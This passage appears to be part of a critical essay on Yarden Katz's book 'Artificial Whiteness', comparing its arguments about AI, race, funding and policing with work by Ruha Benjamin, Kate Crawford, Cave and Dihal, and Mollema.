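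These were fair criticisms of those programs, but the conclusion no longer holds. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit.

So it is no longer a myth that machines rival human thought, since they plainly do in mathematics. The Olympiad systems were also language models, which can do many kinds of task, whereas the Atari player could only pursue a single score. Katz might reply that a mathematics contest does not involve the kind of understanding he had in mind when he showed a program the photograph of Ruby Bridges. That is true, because a proof requires no knowledge of history. But his argument there was about programs that learn from captioned pictures,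 and a system also trained on text about school segregation has another way to learn what was happening in the photograph.

The results don't change Katz's account of who pays for AI and who gains from it, since a company whose AI can prove theorems can still sell to the police. They even strengthen his argument about facial recognition, because he objected to the cameras most when they worked well.

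The abilities of current AI systems are a problem for Katz's claim that AI resembles whiteness. He holds that both are hollow, and he mocks the "ready-made answer" that people talk about AI because the technology has improved. In 2026 that answer is a good one. AI's abilities now give governments and companies a reason to want it that doesn't depend on the vagueness of its name, and whiteness has no comparable abilities to measure. While Katz was writing the book, people warned him that AI was a fad and might soon be forgotten. He guessed that it would last because it "strikes a chord with power", but it has lasted partly because it works.

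## How the book compares with Benjamin and Crawford, and who has used it since

Two better-known books share much of Katz's political argument but don't claim that AI resembles whiteness. Ruha Benjamin's *Race after Technology* (2019) came out a year before *Artificial Whiteness*, and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) a few months after it. Katz quotes Benjamin once, in a note, and agrees with her. His index has no entry for Crawford, but he criticises two of her projects and the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded.

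### The New Jim Code

Benjamin, a sociologist, spent part of her childhood in her grandmother's house off Crenshaw Boulevard in Los Angeles. She remembers boys lining up by the playground fence for police pat-downs, and helicopters so low that the roof shook. She writes that companies and governments now watch people without the noise, and she wants to make that quieter discrimination visible.

Benjamin uses the term "New Jim Code" for new technologies that reproduce existing inequality but that people promote and see as fairer or more objective than the openly discriminatory systems of the past. The name refers to the Jim Crow laws, which kept black and white people apart in the American South until the 1960s. Harvard's notice for her 2019 talk *A New Jim Code?* lists three ways a design can reproduce inequality: it can amplify racial hierarchies outright, ignore social divisions and so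 copy them, or aim to fix racial bias and end up doing the opposite.

One of Benjamin's examples is Beauty AI, an online contest with a "robot jury". More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in selfies, without make-up, glasses or beards, for software to judge on wrinkles, symmetry, skin colour and other features. Nearly all the winners were white. She also describes a navigation program that read the X in a street named after Malcolm X as a Roman numeral and directed a driver to turn onto "Malcolm Ten". She uses this smaller example to argue that codes, legal or digital, reflect the assumptions of the people who write them.

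Benjamin doesn't need to define AI, because her theory applies to a street map as well as to a neural network. In her account, the harm comes from choices that designers make and then forget they made. Her evidence is a collection of products, so a reader can check each case, and one weak example doesn't discredit the book. "Malcolm Ten" probably hurt nobody, though it shows whose history the programmers had in mind. Katz, whose evidence is mostly about sponsors and promoters, explains better than Benjamin why money went to AI, but usually says less about what a particular program did to anyone.

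Katz and Benjamin are closest on facial recognition. Katz quotes Benjamin asking what it means to be included, "and hence more accurately identifiable", in an unjust society. Benjamin compares this inclusion to possession, echoing a line from the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon that she uses as her book's epigraph: "That the tool never possess the [hu]man." Her book also has a chapter on well-meaning repairs, "Technological Benevolence: Do Fixes Fix Us?"

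The objection to a fairer camera was already in print when Katz made it, and he acknowledges this by citing Benjamin and Nabil Hassein. He added an attack on the academics who recommend such reforms, arguing that the reforms strengthen the police and also bring those academics grants, influence and a good conscience. His term "carceral-positive logic" covers both effects, whereas Benjamin's third category covers mainly the first.

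Katz and Benjamin differ more over what to do. Some of the "abolitionist tools" in Benjamin's subtitle are literal tools. She writes approvingly of Appolition, an app that turned its users' spare change into bail money for black people in jail. Katz, who leaves open whether computation should exist at all, could object that a bail app leaves the jail in place. Withdrawing from a university's AI centre also leaves it in place, though, while the app at least gets some people out.

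Benjamin also presented her argument at Microsoft and at Data & Society, two organisations that Katz accuses of serving the prison system. Katz holds that companies and the nonprofits they fund absorb dissent by accommodating it. But asking her question about inclusion at Microsoft does not weaken it, and Katz wrote his book while holding a post at Harvard, whose land purchases he condemns in it. He seems aware of the difficulty, since he told DigiLabour that essentially everyone working in the nonprofit world is complicit to some degree and that activists have to keep renegotiating the terms on which they take part.

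### Mines, workers and data

Crawford begins with Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany around 1900 for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. Investigators eventually found that he was watching his questioners, who unknowingly changed their posture and breathing when he reached the right number. Crawford uses the story to illustrate two myths. The first is that a horse or a computer, given enough training, can acquire something like a human mind. The second is that intelligence exists independently of society, history and politics, which is almost exactly what Katz calls AI's first epistemic forgery. Both writers also draw on the same early critics, Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

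Crawford calls AI "neither artificial nor intelligent" because people make it from fuel, minerals, labour and infrastructure. She uses "AI" to mean a "massive industrial formation" that includes politics, labour, culture and capital, and uses "machine learning" for the techniques.

Crawford argues that AI does harm through extraction. She follows the energy and minerals that AI systems use, the exploited workers behind supposedly automated services, and the data that companies collect from everyone else. Because only the rich can afford to build AI on a large scale, she argues, the systems end up serving interests that are already dominant. She had earlier tried this approach in *Anatomy of an AI System*, a map of everything that goes into one Amazon Echo smart speaker. According to her website, the Museum of Modern Art in New York later acquired the map.

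Crawford also noticed what Katz calls nebulosity. She writes that computer scientists are often uncomfortable with the term "artificial intelligence" but embrace it when they apply for funding or want press coverage, which keeps its meaning "in flux". She gives the point one paragraph, while Katz makes it the centre of his book.

Crawford's choice avoids two of the objections to Katz. The Goodreads reader's point about Chinese surveillance barely applies to her, because any owner of a mine or a data centre can exploit people, and she doesn't need to show that whiteness is involved. Her account also doesn't depend on AI being hollow. Her phrase "nor intelligent" has aged about as badly as Katz's dismissal of human-level AI, now that AI proves theorems, but her account still holds because programs that prove theorems need electricity and minerals too.

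Katz explains why the name "AI" kept attracting money for sixty years while the methods under it changed completely, a question Crawford mostly leaves alone. In his notes, he is also more modest about the comparison with whiteness than in his main text. He writes that he doesn't claim AI is unique, only "at least peculiar", and that he can't think of many other concepts that sit comfortably on the agendas of both Pentagon officials and people who see themselves as heirs to Fanon. That is a better claim than calling whiteness AI's "organizing logic", because finding another such concept would weaken it without refuting it.

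Crawford's book received far more published reviews than Katz's, which had three. Crawford quotes *Science*, *The New Yorker* and *The New York Review of Books* on her website.

### The dispute over AI Now

AI Now opened in 2017 with backing from Microsoft, where Crawford was a researcher. Katz reports that at its founding event, social scientists shared the stage with representatives of Google, Facebook, Intel and the White House. Several of its core members worked or had worked for Google or Microsoft, and Google employees sat on its advisory board. He thinks these ties shaped what the institute could say.

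Some of his evidence for this is poor. He objects that AI Now's 2017 report attributed AI's return to better algorithms, more computing power and more data, as its sponsors did. But people Microsoft had never funded also gave that explanation. Another poor example of what Katz calls the "white voice" is a press release in which the institute spoke of AI's "extraordinary potential upsides", such as helping with climate change.

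Katz's criticism is stronger when he looks at which companies AI Now chose to examine. *Anatomy of an AI System* dealt with Amazon, which was not one of the institute's main backers. In a note, Katz calls the work narrow and says that AI Now did not give Microsoft even this much scrutiny. Microsoft meanwhile supplied computing services to the US immigration authorities and won a ten-billion-dollar contract with the Pentagon. An institute that takes a company's money and studies its competitor needs a good reason. One possible reason is that Amazon's Echo is a common household device and a good subject for a map, but this would hardly explain a lasting silence about Microsoft.

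Katz then gives an example from the summer of 2019 that proves less than he thinks. Microsoft and Palantir were among the sponsors of a privacy law conference hosted by the University of California, Berkeley. Mijente, a group that campaigns against deportations, petitioned the university to cut its ties with Palantir because the firm worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. AI Now circulated the petition, and its codirector, who was also a Google employee, signed a letter with the same demand. Katz remarks that Microsoft "somehow, had disappeared", though Mijente's own research had described the company's importance to ICE.

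Mijente wrote the petition, which named only Palantir, and Katz offers no evidence that AI Now had any say in the wording. The next month Mijente helped to organise a conference whose poster listed seven companies as complicit in surveillance, again without Google or Microsoft. Katz takes this as an example of nonprofits absorbing radical movements. It could equally be a small group focusing on one campaign at a time, especially as they had protested against Microsoft before.

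His case against Data & Society, the centre AI Now's founders came from, has a similar gap. The centre took part in a policy conference with the US Department of Justice, which recommended that criminal justice data be machine-readable and "structured for interoperability", so that different systems could exchange it. Katz points out that Mijente blames interoperability for mass deportation, because it lets ICE check the fingerprints of people in local jails. But the recommendation was about open data, which agencies publish for journalists, businesses and nonprofits to use, not about fingerprints passed privately between police forces. Katz treats the two kinds of sharing as the same thing, though he might fairly say that one makes the other easier.

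AI Now went further on facial recognition than a reader of Katz would expect. It called for strict regulation in 2018. In its December 2019 annual report, it asked governments and businesses to stop using the technology in sensitive social and political settings until researchers had studied the risks and lawmakers had written adequate rules. It also wanted regulators to ban the use of affect recognition, software that supposedly reads emotions from faces, in important decisions about people's lives.

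These dates partly support the history Katz gave DigiLabour, in which activists demanded bans and the experts followed. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, after a local campaign. But by the time Katz's book appeared, AI Now had spent almost a year asking for a halt, which goes much further than repairing the software. AI Now wanted the halt to last until there were good rules for facial recognition, while Katz thinks no rules could make it good in the hands of the police.

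In the same interview, Katz complained that experts had swapped "bias" for "power" without questioning AI itself, but he named nobody. The complaint doesn't fit *Atlas of AI*, though the book is an obvious candidate because "power" is in its subtitle and is the title of its conclusion. Crawford criticises attempts to make training data "fairer" by deleting offensive labels, because they leave untouched the power to classify people in the first place. She also complains that we are told to admire a technology's method when its purpose should come first, and in her introduction she asks what a system optimises, for whom, "and who gets to decide". Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, whom Katz presents as the alternative to AI Now, asks much the same about crime.

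Crawford's conclusion calls for a "politics of refusal", and her examples include dismantling predictive policing and banning facial recognition. She and Katz therefore agree about many particular technologies, but they disagree about institutions. Crawford's *Nature* article "Regulate emotion recognition AI" assumes that the state can be trusted to regulate, while Katz sees the state as one of AI's main customers. His charge of carceral-positive logic applies in part to AI Now's proposals for auditing police software, but it barely applies to the book that Crawford, AI Now's co-founder, later wrote.

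### A different "whiteness of AI"

Katz's title makes it easy to confuse his argument with that of "The Whiteness of AI", a 2020 paper by the Cambridge scholars Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. That paper is about how people picture AI. Robots in films, stock photographs and shops tend to have white faces or white plastic skin, and virtual assistants tend to speak like educated white people. Cave and Dihal suggest that designers in mostly white societies treat white as the default and associate intelligence and professional skill with white people. They also suggest that a future full of white machines lets white audiences imagine a life of leisure with no people of colour in it, even as servants.

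Katz covers some of the same ground as Cave and Dihal when he discusses promoters who compare robots to slaves. But he says that the whiteness in AI is "also subtler than all that", and he could make his main argument about a program with no face or voice. If every company gave its robots brown skin, that would address some of Cave and Dihal's criticism, but Katz would probably see it as another progressive veneer.

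In 2021 the online magazine Quillette ran a hostile piece about Cave and Dihal's paper, but criticism of their theory about the colour of robots doesn't apply to Katz's theory about the Pentagon's grants. Katz doesn't cite the paper, which appeared only a few months before his book. His bibliography includes a newspaper article by Cave on the need to "democratise AI", a proposal quite unlike Katz's own.

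### Translations and later work

Katz's *Publications* page lists a Japanese translation of *Artificial Whiteness* from Sayusha Press and a Portuguese one from the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. The Portuguese edition is especially fitting because the book discusses Blackstone's and Harvard's activities in the Brazilian countryside.

Some scholars have preferred Katz's work from before the book. His article "Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution" describes how big data was relabelled as AI, and a chapter in the 2022 collection *Technology Ethics in Action* draws on it. This part of his case depends least on his claims about whiteness. A scholar can accept that companies and universities talked up a revolution for their own benefit without having an opinion on whether AI resembles a racial ideology.

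Scholars of AI and colonialism have meanwhile taken up questions similar to Katz's. Mollema (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht University, argues in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* that AI reinforces "Western universalism" by imposing the values of former colonial powers on the global South as if they belonged to everyone. Mollema also draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, as Katz does, and describes whiteness as a category that came to determine who counted as fully human, rather than as a skin colour.

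Mollema also wants to decolonise AI because it strengthens digital capitalism and uses up energy and natural resources. The second reason is closer to Crawford's argument than to Katz's. Mollema takes the word "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian thinker Achille Mbembe and uses it to mean abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI creates or reinforces. People would do this while designing and producing AI systems, using knowledge from the global South.

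Katz would object to this remedy because it leaves AI in existence and gives experts a new task. In a note, he complains that academics have applied "decolonization" to all kinds of initiatives with no thought of returning any land. Mollema himself warns that reformers may adopt the language of decolonisation and remove what was radical in it, but he still thinks a decolonial AI is worth pursuing. Designers could at least start working towards his goal, whereas Katz wants them to stop designing AI.

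Katz has since gone back to the older science of intelligence. The *Publications* page includes "Intelligence Under Racial Capitalism", on the path from eugenics to standardised tests and online learning, and a piece about Passover and Shifra and Puah, the midwives in the Book of Exodus who disobey Pharaoh's order to kill newborn boys. Neither title mentions AI. This is consistent with his comment to DigiLabour that refusing AI should be part of a wider struggle against white supremacy and imperialism, partly so that nobody mistakes AI for something new and exceptional.

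Katz returned to AI in May 2025, in an essay with the writer Justin Podur about the war in Gaza. They refused to treat AI as the war's driving force. Katz had given the reasoning in the interview, where he said that algorithms are inert, that they "can't jump out of the computer and throw someone in prison", and that anyone can unplug a computer. He thinks talk of what the machines are doing distracts from the governments and armies that use them. He is right that an army is responsible for what it bombs, whatever software it uses to choose the targets. But software that finds targets faster than people can may let an army bomb many more of them, and a critic of the war has reason to care about that too.
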